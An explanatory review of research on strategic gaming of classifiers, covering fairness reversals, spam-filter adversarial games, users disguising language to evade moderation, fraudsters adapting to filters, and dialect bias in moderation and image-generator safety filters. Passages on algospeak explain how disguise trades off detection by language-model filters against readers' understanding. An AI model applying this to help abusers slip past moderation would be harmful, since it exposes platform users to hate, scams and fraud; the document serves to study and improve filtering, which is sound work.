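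*Unfairness Despite Awareness* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, explains why training often produces a selective classifier. If members of the advantaged group are over-represented just above the ordinary threshold, rejecting these borderline cases narrows the gap and reduces accuracy only slightly. But the people rejected are now just below the new threshold, so they need to change the least to be accepted again.

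When fairness means equal selection rates, the fair classifier is more selective only if the weight α is above zero and no higher than a limit that depends on the population. A modest weight is therefore riskier than a large one, but an institution that wants to keep most of its accuracy would naturally choose a modest one. In some populations the limit is zero or below, so no weight makes the classifier more selective.

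Selectivity also guarantees that the fair classifier is more accurate than the unconstrained one at some budget, though not necessarily the one at which the gaps reverse. An institution that had ignored gaming might then gain accuracy from the constraint, even though the constraint had failed to make its decisions fairer.

### Tests on benchmark data

Estornell and colleagues looked for reversals in five datasets often used to test fair classifiers. The datasets cover working adults' incomes, crime in American communities, law students' bar exam results, school pupils' mathematics grades and applicants' creditworthiness, with groups defined by gender, race or age. The researchers trained four types of ordinary model: logistic regression, support vector machines, neural networks and gradient-boosted trees. They then applied three fairness methods and used a program to search for each person's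 best response at different budgets.

Reversals were common but not universal, and in many cases they covered a wide range of budgets. They were most frequent and largest at intermediate values of α. In every case the gap vanished at a large enough budget, but it often grew first, sometimes more for the fair classifier than for the ordinary one.

Three cases show how differently a classifier can narrow the gap. The figures show the share of each group that received the favourable prediction before anyone responded.

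| Favourable prediction | Groups | Ordinary classifier | Fair classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Men / women | 63% / 45% | 42% / 39% |
| Low crime in the community | White / non-white | 84% / 26% | 62% / 23% |
| Passing the bar exam | White / non-white | 64% / 35% | 62% / 51% |

In the income data, the fair classifier cut the gap from 18 points to 3 by turning down far more men and also more women. At some budgets, this led to a reversal, in which the fair classifier became less fair than the ordinary one. In the law school data, the fair classifier cut the gap from 29 points to 11, almost entirely by accepting more non-white students, and it stayed fairer than the ordinary classifier over a broad range of budgets. In these experiments, classifiers that became fair by accepting more people did not produce reversals.

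The route a classifier takes depends on more than the dataset. The law school case above used two features, but Estornell and colleagues found that reversal was common when they used all the ordinal features in the same data for the 2021 version. In the COMPAS reoffending data, reversal was infrequent when they used many features, although thresholds on single features usually met the condition for it. They attribute this partly to the best predictors of reoffending being less closely tied to race than the best predictors in the other datasets.

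### When people can misstate their group

In the example, the institution could avoid selectivity by keeping the threshold at 0.7 for Group A and lowering it to 0.5 for Group B. It would then accept 37.5% of each group, and if everyone raised their score by the same amount, the two acceptance rates would rise but stay equal.

This works only if the institution knows which group each person belongs to. If members of A can claim to belong to B, those who score between 0.5 and 0.7 will do so, without changing their scores. The institution then accepts 62.5% of A and 37.5% of B, so the gap is again 25 points, as it was with the ordinary threshold.

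Estornell and colleagues tested this with EqOdds, a method that adjusts an ordinary classifier's predictions differently for each group. They let the simulated applicants misreport their group as they would any other feature, but calculated the gap using people's true groups. The reversals were stronger than for classifiers that didn't use group membership. Fairness changed sharply at a budget of 1, the exact amount applicants needed to misreport their group. Above that budget, anyone who stood to gain from misreporting could do it.

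### Hiding the constraint

*Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that hiding a fairness rule to keep people from exploiting it harms both the institution and applicants. In the paper's model, applicants who don't know the rule aim at the wrong target, so the institution accepts fewer qualified people, and applicants in both groups put more effort into trying to be accepted.

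In one proposed compromise, the institution publishes a list of possible constraints, such as demographic parity and equalized odds, but doesn't reveal which one it uses. Applicants apply repeatedly and revise their guesses after each decision. In tests with simulated applicants on three real datasets and one synthetic one, this produced smaller selection gaps than full disclosure and avoided most of the harm that full secrecy did to qualified people.

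The benefit may not last. Lv and colleagues prove that applicants' beliefs converge on the true constraint, after which secrecy no longer protects the institution. In one of their tests, the selection gap rose from 0.170 after five rounds to 0.188 after forty when applicants learned slowly, and from 0.182 to 0.196 when they learned fast. Few people apply for the same loan forty times, but applicants can learn from one another.

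Concealing the constraint also has limited effect. In the worked example, applicants need to know only that the threshold is 0.9, and it makes no difference to them whether the institution chose it for fairness.

### When unqualified people imitate qualified ones

Both classifiers in the reversal experiments were trained without accounting for gaming. In *Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation*, Zhang, Khalili and colleagues (2022) examine how the gap is affected when the institution anticipates gaming, and whether a fairness constraint increases or reduces gaming.

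They study a different kind of gaming, in which people replace their score entirely instead of raising it by a few points. Their main example is a student who pays someone else to sit an exam. Her new score is drawn from the range of scores that qualified people obtain. She knows the price but not what score she will get. The price varies at random for each person, and the institution knows only how it is distributed in each group. Only unqualified people cheat this way, because qualified people gain nothing from it. The institution may set a separate threshold for each group.

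If acceptance is worth 1, an unqualified person imitates whenever the price is no higher than

Δ(θ) = P(score ≥ θ if qualified) − P(score ≥ θ if unqualified),

which is how much imitation raises her chance of acceptance at threshold θ. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4.7, centred on 5 for qualified people and −5 for unqualified people. At a threshold of 0, 86% of qualified and 14% of unqualified people pass, so imitation adds 71 points to an unqualified person's chance. At a threshold of 5 it adds only 48, because half of the qualified people fail. At −5 it also adds 48, because half of the unqualified people pass anyway.

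Imitation is therefore most tempting at an intermediate threshold, and an institution can discourage it by raising or lowering the threshold from there. In the earlier models, where people could raise their scores by a limited amount, only a higher threshold helped.

Whether an institution that expects gaming raises or lowers its threshold depends on how much of the group is qualified. Suppose accepting an unqualified person hurts the institution as much as accepting a qualified one helps it. If most of the group is qualified, the best threshold is below the peak even without gaming, and the institution lowers it further when it expects gaming. If most of the group is unqualified, the best threshold without gaming is above the peak, and the institution raises it further.

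When one group is mostly qualified and the other mostly unqualified, these precautions push the two thresholds apart and widen the gap. Zhang and colleagues prove this under a condition on the score distributions. The condition holds, for example, if qualified people's scores are distributed the same way in both groups, and unqualified people's scores are too. They calculate the gap from the scores people had before gaming, so the widening comes entirely from the institution's change of thresholds.

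They also simulated lending with American credit scores, in which African-American borrowers were at a disadvantage compared with white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. All three gaps widened when the lender anticipated gaming, and widened further when the researchers made gaming easier for African-American borrowers. Easier gaming helps a group when all groups share one threshold, but when each group has its own, the lender responds by raising the threshold for that group alone.

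An institution that anticipates gaming can narrow the gap between groups if most people in both groups are unqualified and gaming is easy enough for the advantaged group. The institution then raises the advantaged group's threshold, which can shrink the gap or put the other group ahead. In the simulation, this happened between Hispanic and African-American borrowers as gaming became easier for Hispanic borrowers.

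A fairness constraint changes the thresholds again, usually raising one group's and lowering the other's. Its effect on gaming depends on where each ends up relative to the threshold at which gaming peaks. For example, suppose a large group is nearly all qualified and a small one is mostly unqualified. The constraint raises the large group's threshold slightly, towards the peak, so more of its unqualified members imitate. It lowers the small group's threshold from above the peak to well below it, where imitation gains little, so fewer of its unqualified members imitate.

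If the small group's threshold had fallen only part of the way, it would have been nearer the peak, and gaming would have increased in both groups. Zhang and colleagues found such increases when they simulated constraints for African-American and Hispanic borrowers. Gaming can instead decrease in both groups when most people in each group are qualified, but only a slim majority in the larger one. The larger group's threshold then starts slightly below the peak and drops a little, while the smaller group's rises from below the peak to above it.

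A fairness constraint can even benefit an institution that ignores gaming. In two simulated cases with white and Asian borrowers, a lender that ignored gaming did slightly better on both groups when it equalised their true positive rates than when it didn't.

In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025) model people who can choose between gaming and real improvement. They find that if the institution doesn't expect people to respond, a fairness constraint can weaken a disadvantaged group's incentive to improve, even while it equalises decisions. An institution that does expect a response can set thresholds that make improvement worthwhile, which they present as a third way to reduce a gap, alongside inclusiveness and selectivity. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) considers individual fairness, the requirement that similar people receive similar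 decisions. This requirement gives people a reason to copy applicants who have already been accepted.

### From simulated gaming to real applicants

These experiments use real records but simulate how people respond. Nobody in the income data was applying for anything, and the crime data describe whole communities, not individuals. Zhang and colleagues used real credit scores but had to assume how hard gaming is, because they had no data on it. Estornell and colleagues gave everyone the same budget for gaming, although a gap can open just because gaming is harder for some groups than for others. Their experiments therefore show that reversal can occur in realistic populations, but not how often it occurs in practice or what budgets real applicants have.

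The simulated applicants are also better at gaming the classifier than people are, because they know it exactly and find the easiest change that works. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) tested people on a similar task. Participants tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one. The errors grew when the model had more features or more uneven weights. When the weights were similar, some participants put too much effort into whichever feature had started lower.

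Ebrahimi and colleagues show that such mistakes can hurt the institution as well as protect it, for instance if many qualified people fall short of the threshold while unqualified people overshoot it. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) argues that loss aversion and distorted beliefs about the chance of approval also make people depart systematically from the ideal response.

These mistakes could make reversal rarer or more common. The proof assumes that everyone within reach of the threshold crosses it, and people who fall short weaken the effect. But even with imperfect gaming, some of the gap will return if the people a fair classifier only just rejected are the most likely to get back in and most of them belong to the advantaged group.

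### Do people change their declared group?

There is field evidence on people changing the group they say they belong to, one of the responses in the simulations. It comes from policies that treat groups differently, not from fair classifiers, but the incentive is similar.

Several US states have banned affirmative action in public hiring, contracting and university admissions. In *Incentives to Identify*, Antman and Duncan (2019) used census and survey data to compare how people described their race with and without a ban. They focused on people who reported mixed ancestry, who could truthfully give more than one answer.

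After a ban on affirmative action, people with both Asian and other ancestry became 12% to 21% more likely to identify as Asian. The effect was larger for those who listed their Asian ancestry second, who probably had a more distant connection to it. This fits a strategic explanation if identifying as Asian had been a disadvantage under affirmative action, because the ban would have removed that disadvantage.

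The results for people with some Black ancestry do not fit the incentives. If affirmative action had given them a reason to identify as Black, a ban should have made them less likely to do so. Antman and Duncan originally reported a fall of about 30%, but it came from a coding error that misclassified 0.55% of the sample. After the correction, multiracial children with African ancestry became 2% to 4% more likely to be identified as Black under a ban. Most of the estimates for Black identification also lost statistical significance when Antman and Duncan added data up to 2017. In their erratum, they still conclude that identification responds to policy, but it is hard to call a response gaming when it runs against the incentive. They suggest that a ban may prompt more discussion of race, or that affirmative action attaches a social penalty to claiming a minority identity.

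The data also come from census and survey forms, which aren't used in admissions, so they can show that a policy affects how people identify, but not how many would misstate their group on an application.

Evidence from Brazil is closer to the simulated case, because applicants' declared race itself affected admission. The University of Brasília reserved 20% of its places for applicants who identified as black. Francis and Tannuri-Pianto (2013), in *Endogenous Race in Brazil*, surveyed its students and found that the quotas had a significant effect on the race they reported. The students didn't necessarily lie, since racial categories in Brazil overlap and many people could sincerely choose more than one. Brazil's federal universities have since set up commissions to check applicants' declarations, which makes false claims harder but also means that officials now decide who counts as black.

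## How abusers change their behaviour to escape a filter

An applicant who games a rule needs nothing more once approved, but a spammer whose message passes the filter still has to persuade somebody to buy, click or reply. Similarly, a fraudulent payment must look ordinary and still move the money. Changes that help a message pass the filter can make it less persuasive, so abusers face a limit that applicants don't. Abusers and platforms also have no common interest, because there is no spam that a platform wants to let through.

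### The game between a filter and a spammer

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled this contest as a formal game in *Adversarial Classification* (2004), eleven years before Hardt and colleagues did the same for applicants. At the time, engineers repaired spam filters by hand whenever spammers found a way around them, and the paper was a first attempt to automate some of that work.

The filter's owner gains from each correct decision and loses from each mistake. In the paper's experiments, the owner loses 1 point for letting a spam message through and 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking a genuine one. The owner may also have to pay to measure a feature. This is almost free for email, but in counter-terrorism it can take many staff and expensive equipment. The spammer gains when a message gets through and loses something for every change made to it. People who send genuine mail change nothing,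 unlike the qualified applicants in the earlier game, who had to raise their scores to keep up.

The filter, of a type called naive Bayes, gives each word points according to how much more common it is in spam than in genuine mail. It blocks any message whose total is above a threshold. The game then has three steps:

1. The owner trains the filter on past mail, as if nobody would respond to it.
2. The spammer looks for the cheapest changes that would bring each message down to the threshold, and makes them if they cost less than getting through is worth.
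3. The owner works out what the spammer will do and rebuilds the filter to match.

Suppose getting a message through the filter is worth the effort of 20 changes to a spammer, and each change lowers the message's spam score by 2 points. The spammer will change a message that scores 12 points above the threshold, because it needs only six changes, but not one that scores 50 points above it, because that needs 25.

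To rebuild the filter, the owner needs to know how likely a message x′ is to turn up as spam once the spammer has responded. This is the combined probability of all the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into x′:

P(x′ arrives | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x with A(x) = x′,

where A(x) is the version of x that the spammer chooses to send. A harmless-looking message becomes suspicious if it is just what a disguised piece of spam would look like.

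Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 genuine messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. With the penalty for blocking genuine mail set at 10, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages. Once a simulated spammer could make up to 20 changes to each message, that filter missed all 481. The rebuilt filter missed 93 and blocked no genuine messages, while the ordinary one had blocked two. When the spammer's changes had to preserve the meaning of the text, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the rebuilt one missed 164.

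The recovery depends on the owner correctly predicting what the spammer will do. The formula gives a probability of zero to any spam message that the spammer had the means to disguise but sent unchanged, so the rebuilt filter would let through spam from someone who didn't bother to disguise it. The zero probability also explains why the filter blocks less genuine mail, since it no longer flags messages that merely resemble undisguised spam.

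The spammer in the model also knows the filter perfectly, which Lowd and Meek called unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. They instead studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to get past it, and found efficient ways to do so for simple filters that add up points. Keeping such a filter secret therefore gives it only limited protection.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, and it never settled. Words that made spam look innocent stopped working once they became common in spam. When the spammer dropped them, they began to look innocent again, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. In every round, a filter designed to anticipate the spammer's changes did better than one that wasn't. The paper states, without printing a proof, that a stable outcome exists if every possible change either costs one unit or is impossible, but finding it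 requires knowing the probability of every possible message.

### Moderated tags on Instagram

The best-known early study of evasion by real users is *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (Chancellor et al., 2016). It examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 to find out how communities that encouraged eating disorders responded after Instagram blocked searches for some of their tags and put warnings on others. Many of the people posting were probably ill, and "abuser" is the wrong word for them, but they had the same problem as a spammer, because a tag is useful only if other people can find it.

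Researchers found 672 variant spellings of 17 moderated tags, or about 40 per tag. The variants grew more complex over time, and posts that used them received 15% to 30% more engagement.

This was a natural experiment, since Instagram, not the researchers, decided which tags to restrict. It leaves little doubt that people evaded the restrictions. It doesn't show that the restrictions made these communities more active, because there was no comparison group, such as a similar community that Instagram had left alone. Instagram was growing quickly in those years, so engagement might have risen anyway. The people who took up the variants may also have been the most committed members, whose posts would have done well under the old tags. Anyone who lost interest when a tag stopped working would not appear in the data on the variants.

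### Studies with a comparison group

Later studies had better comparisons, and several found that moderation reduced abuse.

Facebook scores comments by how likely they are to break its rules on violence and incitement. It hides comments above one threshold, and above a higher one it deletes them and warns the commenter. Comments just above and just below a threshold are nearly alike, so comparing what happens after each comes close to an experiment. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) made this comparison using 412 million comments in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*. Among people with no recent violations, a deletion reduced hidden or deleted comments over the following week by about 0.12 per person, roughly half the average of 0.23 for people just below the threshold. People who had a comment deleted also commented less at first, but this effect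 faded within a month, while the fall in rule-breaking lasted.

The study counts only the comments that Facebook caught, so someone who learned to disguise threats would look like someone who had stopped making them. But disguise does not easily explain why, in short threads, a deletion also reduced rule-breaking by the other participants. They saw no sign that Facebook had deleted anything, so they had no new reason to disguise what they wrote.

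Reddit is divided into forums and has closed hateful ones several times. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) studied two that it banned in 2015, one for mocking fat people and one for racism. They compared the forums' users with similar users elsewhere on the site. More of the banned forums' users left Reddit than expected, and those who stayed cut their use of hateful words by at least 80%. The forums they moved to did not become more hateful, though the researchers note that some of the behaviour may have moved to other websites.

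Part of that 80% is automatic. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, point out that the earlier work counted posts inside the banned forums, so the total would have fallen even if nobody had changed their behaviour elsewhere. They excluded such posts when they studied a larger ban in June 2020, in which Reddit closed about 2,000 forums but left their users' accounts open. Affected users' use of slurs in the rest of Reddit fell by about 20% relative to other users, and there was still a fall when they were compared with people in the same discussions. This is a more believable estimate of how much people changed. But a list of slurs can't detect hatred expressed in other words, and they acknowledge that this could bias the result if evasion is common.

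Milder measures have had less effect. Hiding Facebook comments had no detectable effect on what people posted afterwards. Reddit sometimes "quarantines" a forum, which leaves it open but makes it harder to come across. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (2020) found no significant change in misogynistic language in one quarantined forum or in racist language in another. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (Russo, Styzcen and colleagues, 2025) looked at a forum that helps people leave misogynistic online movements. Participation there rose after Reddit banned a related radical forum, but not after it quarantined one.

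Instagram's restrictions on tags were also among the milder measures, which may be partly why they achieved so little. The pattern comes from a few cases, and *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026), which summarises this research, concludes that no measure works equally well for all users and in all contexts.

People also have little reason to disguise what a platform rarely removes. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months later. After adjusting for other differences between tweets, the researchers found that hateful tweets were hardly more likely to disappear than neutral ones, while scams were 29 percentage points more likely to. Scammers on Twitter at that time therefore had much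 more need to adapt than people who posted hate.

### How disguise loses readers

*Algospeak* is a popular name for language that people alter so that other people will understand it but automated moderation won't. Secret codes usually have the opposite purpose, which is to keep other people out. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, give a formal account of its limits. As a message becomes more disguised, a filter is less likely to detect it, but readers are also less likely to understand it. If U(d) is the share of readers who understand a message at disguise level d, and D(d) is the chance that the filter detects it, an abuser who wants the largest audience chooses the d that maximises

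U(d) × (1 − D(d)).

Some invented numbers show what this implies.

| Disguise | Readers who would understand | Chance of detection | Expected share of readers reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 90% | 9.5% |
| Moderate | 70% | 40% | 42% |
| Heavy | 20% | 10% | 18% |

The abuser chooses moderate disguise. Suppose the platform then improves its filter to detect 80% of moderately disguised messages. Their reach falls to 14%, so the abuser switches to heavy disguise, which has a reach of 18%. The filter now catches 10% of this abuser's messages, down from 40%, yet the messages reach less than half as many people. A platform that judged its filter only by the share of abuse it caught would think the improvement had failed.

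Fillies and colleagues tested both halves of the trade-off on misinformation about COVID-19. They wrote 20 short false statements, and a researcher altered each one using seven kinds of disguise at five levels, from about 10% of the words to about 50%, which produced 700 items. Seven language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified each item as misinformation or not. A separate test measured whether the models could recover the original words.

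Seven models and seven kinds of disguise gave 49 combinations. Detection fell significantly as disguise increased in 42 of them, and understanding fell in 33. Both parts of the theory therefore have some support, but the evidence that understanding falls is weaker.

That half of the theory is about human readers, and the study had none. People can also often get the point from context without recovering the exact words. With one kind of disguise, GPT-4o-mini usually failed to recover the original after a single altered word, but it took nearly three altered words to get half of the statements past the same model. If people read the same way, they would stop understanding this disguise before it fooled the filter. People who share a background probably do much better, and the theory allows for groups with enough common knowledge to understand heavier disguise. The limit should therefore be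 tighter for a scammer writing to strangers than for a community like the ones on Instagram, whose members could learn new tags from one another. The experiment covers only one topic in English, so we don't know how much tighter.

### Language models on both sides

Instagram restricted particular tags, so people could escape the restrictions by changing the spelling. Simple respellings had little effect on most of the language models that Fillies and colleagues tested, so a platform that uses such models can prevent some of the easiest evasion without listing every variant in advance.

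A filter that understands disguised text must also avoid false alarms. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested several language models on coded language in real Chinese customer reviews, and none was best on every measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most coded reviews but also raised more false alarms. Tonneau and colleagues found a similar problem with ordinary hate speech. GPT-5.1 caught much of the hate in the tweets they studied only by also flagging many that weren't hateful. Newer models may do better, but the people who labelled the tweets agreed with one another only moderately, which limits how well any model can score. False alarms can also affect some groups more than others, such as speakers of a dialect that the filter handles badly.

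Tonneau and colleagues had more success using models to decide which tweets human reviewers should see first. When smaller specialised models ranked the tweets, about half of the hateful ones were in the top 3.2%. In a simulation, reviewers working down such a list at Twitter's reported staffing levels reduced users' exposure to hate by about a quarter. Preventing 80% of the exposure to English-language hate would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue.

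Meta has moved the other way. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI did half of the company's content review by June 2026. Meta says that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that employees say the systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and remove posts they shouldn't. Both accounts could be true, since an average can improve while difficult cases get worse. Meta's figures also don't show how the systems will perform once abusers have adapted to them. In Dalvi and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary spam filter caught 80% of spam before the spammer adapted and none afterwards.

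MediaPost's *Meta: We're Using AI To Fight Child Sex Abuse Ads* (2026) describes a language model that Meta trained to find harmless-looking ads suspected of leading people to illegal content. Such ads have to give their intended customers some clue about what they offer, and a model can learn to find that clue.

Abusers have language models too. Fillies and colleagues cite their use in phishing, misinformation and networks of fake political accounts, but didn't measure how well the models disguise a message. In the spam game, a language model most obviously reduces the effort each change takes. If a change takes 0.5 units of effort instead of 1, the message that needed 25 changes takes 12.5 units to disguise. Getting through is worth 20 units to the spammer, who now sends it. Easier changes let more messages past a fixed filter, but the messages must still make sense to the people who receive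 them.

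## How evasion and filtering shift errors between groups

Fraudsters and spammers who get past a filter can also cause trouble for innocent people, without intending to or even knowing it. When an old warning sign stops working, a bank or platform has to rely on others, and these may fit innocent people in one group more often than in another.

For example, a fraudster might apply for a bank account under a stolen or invented identity, run up debt on the credit card that comes with it, and disappear. The bank rejects any application that its classifier flags, so a false positive means an honest customer can't open an account.

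### How disguise in one group changes the errors

Suppose a bank has two groups of applicants, each with 10,000 honest people and 100 fraudsters. It allows up to 1,000 false positives in total, or 5% of honest applicants. In each group, 80 fraudsters and 100 honest people give email addresses that look fake, and another 10 fraudsters and 400 honest people give phone numbers that don't work. If the bank rejects both kinds of application, it turns away 5% of honest applicants and catches 90% of fraudsters in each group.

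The fraudsters in Group A then switch to convincing email addresses. They still have to give a home address they only just started using, so they look like the 1,600 honest members of Group A who have recently moved.

If the bank keeps its filter, it catches only 10 of the 100 fraudsters in Group A. Its false positives stay the same, because the honest applicants haven't changed. If the bank retrains the filter, it will place its 1,000 false positives where it catches the most fraud. It will first flag applicants in Group B with fake-looking emails, catching 80 fraudsters for 100 false positives. The other 900 false positives will all fall on recent movers in Group A, who include one fraudster for every 20 honest people, compared with one for every 40 among people whose phone numbers don't work.

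| | Honest applicants rejected (A / B) | Fraud caught (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fraudsters adapt | 5% / 5% | 90% / 90% |
| After they adapt, same filter | 5% / 5% | 10% / 90% |
| After they adapt, retrained filter | 9% / 1% | 45% / 80% |

Honest members of Group A are now nine times as likely to be turned away as honest members of Group B. Those in Group A may have no connection with the fraudsters, who are only using identities like theirs. A bank that checked only the overall false positive rate would miss this disparity, because that rate is 5% in every row.

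False positives don't always move this way. If Group A's 80 fraudsters had spread evenly among all its honest applicants, the bank would gain little by flagging more people there. The false positive rates would stay at 5%, and most of the fraud in Group A would get through.

Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, made fraud harder to detect in one of two groups with equal fraud rates. That group had more false positives and more missed fraud, which is the pattern in the table's last row. When one group instead had more fraud, it had more false positives but a smaller share of its fraud went undetected. Hiding people's group from the models widened the gap in false positives. Nobody adapted in this experiment, so it supports only the second half of the argument, about what a filter does when fraud is harder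 to detect in one group.

### The adaptive-fraudster experiment

Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, took adaptation into account. They used more than 500,000 applications submitted through a large bank's website over eight months, about 1% of them fraudulent. They trained 50 models on the first six months and tested them on the last two, holding the overall false positive rate at 5%, the limit banks usually require. They measured performance as the share of fraud caught, and fairness as the lower group false positive rate divided by the higher one.

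The researchers assigned the applications to two invented groups of equal size and with equal fraud rates. They also added two invented features that made fraud easier to detect in one group during the training months. They then compared three situations. In the first, the features kept working in the test months. In the second, that group's fraudsters had adapted, and the features no longer helped predict fraud. In the third, the features had never existed.

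The models that did best in the first situation caught less fraud and were less fair in the second. They were also no longer the best or the fairest of the 50, so a bank that chose its model on past results would have chosen badly. Contrary to the researchers' hopes, they did worse than the models in the third situation once the two features became useless, because they had relied on those features and learned too little from the rest of the application.

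The applications were real, but the groups, the two features and the adaptation were synthetic. The experiment therefore shows that adaptation can make a filter less fair, but not that fraudsters had made this bank's filter less fair. Pombal and colleagues note that a different shift could have done more or less damage. Disguise alone can't explain the result, because a fixed model's false positive rates depend only on honest applicants, as the second row of the table shows. The simulated shift probably changed honest applicants' features too.

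In *Turning the Tables*, Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) generated a set of public datasets from real bank applications and built a similar shift into one of them. The models' performance fell sharply, and they were no fairer than on a dataset where the helpful features stayed predictive.

The basic dataset from Jesus and colleagues, which is based on real applications and has no added adaptation, suggests a simpler way for fraudsters to make a filter unfair. The best models flagged honest applicants over 50 more than three times as often as younger honest applicants. Fraud was about twice as common among the older applicants, and the researchers guess that fraudsters may prefer to impersonate older people because banks give them more credit. If so, the fraudsters' choice of victims was enough to make the models flag more honest people of the same age.

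### Filters that react to dialect

Text filters can make more errors on some groups' writing than on others', even when nobody is trying to evade them. A filter trained mostly on standard English may flag harmless text in another dialect because of its grammar or vocabulary.

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested filters that check a user's written request before an image generator draws anything. They began with 4,616 requests in standard American English, 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless. A language model rewrote each request in five dialects, giving 23,080 pairs of a standard request and its dialect version. The researchers ran these through three filters: NSFW-T, an open-source classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a request with a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation service.

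| Dialect | Harmless requests flagged by NSFW-T | Harmful requests caught by NSFW-T | Harmful requests caught by LatentGuard | Harmful requests caught by OpenAI's service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 71.6% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 88.1% | 52.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 76.1% | 45.2% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 74.1% | 41.9% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 69.4% | 34.6% | 29.8% |
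| Jamaican | 8.0% | 73.2% | 41.7% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T flagged the same harmless requests twice as often in African American English as in standard English, and almost three times as often in Chicano English. One description of a photograph of an unmade bed scored 0.07 out of 1 for toxicity in standard English and 0.69 in African American English.

NSFW-T also caught more of the harmful requests in African American English, much as if it had a lower threshold for that dialect. With Chicano English, the filter became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which a lower threshold doesn't explain. False positives rose by 28 points and correct detections by less than five.

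OpenAI's service flagged only about 0.2% of harmless requests in any dialect, but it missed more harmful requests in four of the five English dialects than in standard English, with no clear change for Indian English. It also missed more in Bavarian than in standard German, and more in Egyptian than in standard Arabic. The same dialect can therefore cause false alarms in one filter and missed harm in another.

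### Typos as a control

A filter might react to any unfamiliar text, not to dialect in particular. To check, Kim and colleagues added random typos to each standard request until it was as far from the original as the dialect version was. They measured this distance using an embedding, which represents a text as a list of numbers so that similar texts have similar numbers.

The typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a percentage point in every comparison, so this kind of unfamiliarity can't explain the rises of 17 and 28 points in African American and Chicano English.

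The typo control supports the results for OpenAI's service less strongly. The service's detection rate fell by 4.6 points for Jamaican English, but typos alone lowered it by 2.8 points, so more than half of the drop may come from unfamiliar text in general. For African American English, typos account for 1.2 points of the 3.1-point drop.

The embedding may also miss differences between typos and dialect, since typos damage spelling while dialect changes words and grammar. A more serious weakness is that no native speakers wrote or checked the dialect requests. When another model translated them back into standard English, an automated judge found the same content in 98.5% of pairs, so the meaning had mostly survived, but the wording may still have been unnatural. The harmless Chicano requests, which caused the most false alarms, had also moved furthest from their originals in the embedding.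 The audit shows how filters treat a language model's version of these dialects, and the rates for real speakers could be higher or lower.

### Why group-balanced training helped

To find out whether the training data caused the problem, Kim and colleagues retrained a filter of the same type as NSFW-T. When they trained it only on standard English, its accuracy was 95% on average but 68% on the worst combination of dialect and label. Its false positive rates in the dialects and in standard English differed by 11.5 points on average. They then trained it on the same number of requests, divided equally among the six varieties of English. The gap disappeared, and accuracy on the worst combination rose to 99.95%.

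A filter trained only on standard English has no examples showing that harmless requests can also be in dialect. Balanced training provides those examples, and only a few are needed. The gap was below 0.2 points once 1% of the training data was in dialect.

When only 0.5% of the training examples were in dialect, ordinary training left a gap of 5.2 points. Drawing each small batch equally from every dialect and label, so that the filter trained on the few dialect examples more often, reduced the gap to 3.0 points. GroupDRO, which also concentrates on whichever group has the highest error, reduced it to 2.9. Most of the improvement therefore came from balanced sampling, but results varied so much between training runs that even this improvement is uncertain.

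The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so the filter may have reached its nearly perfect accuracy by learning to tell the collections apart. The test requests also came from the same translation process as the training requests. Balanced training is a promising remedy, but this experiment doesn't show that it would work as well on messages people wrote themselves.

### What audits of commercial services found

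Many websites use filters from the same moderation company, so that company's errors can affect users of all those sites. In 2024, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, the Google company that runs Perspective (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025). The services may have changed since then.

Results varied widely with the service and the kind of text. On a set of mostly indirect, machine-written hate, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful statements and flagged 1% of the harmless ones. On a set of longer comments with more open hate, Google's service missed 2% of the hateful comments but flagged 58% of the harmless ones.

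All five services relied heavily on words for groups of people, such as "gay" or "Muslim". When the researchers changed only the group mentioned in neutral sentences, every service scored the sentences about LGBTQIA+ people as more hateful than those about the majority group. This bias concerns whom a message is about, while the dialect results concern how someone writes. The two overlap when people discuss their own group, reclaim a slur or quote an insult to object to it.

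Hartmann and colleagues also examined about 2,000 errors by hand. Indirect hate, which uses no obvious hate words, made up 19% to 28% of each service's misses, while altered spellings made up at most 3%. Between 1% and 7% of the false positives involved dialect. These are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often dialect speakers are flagged.

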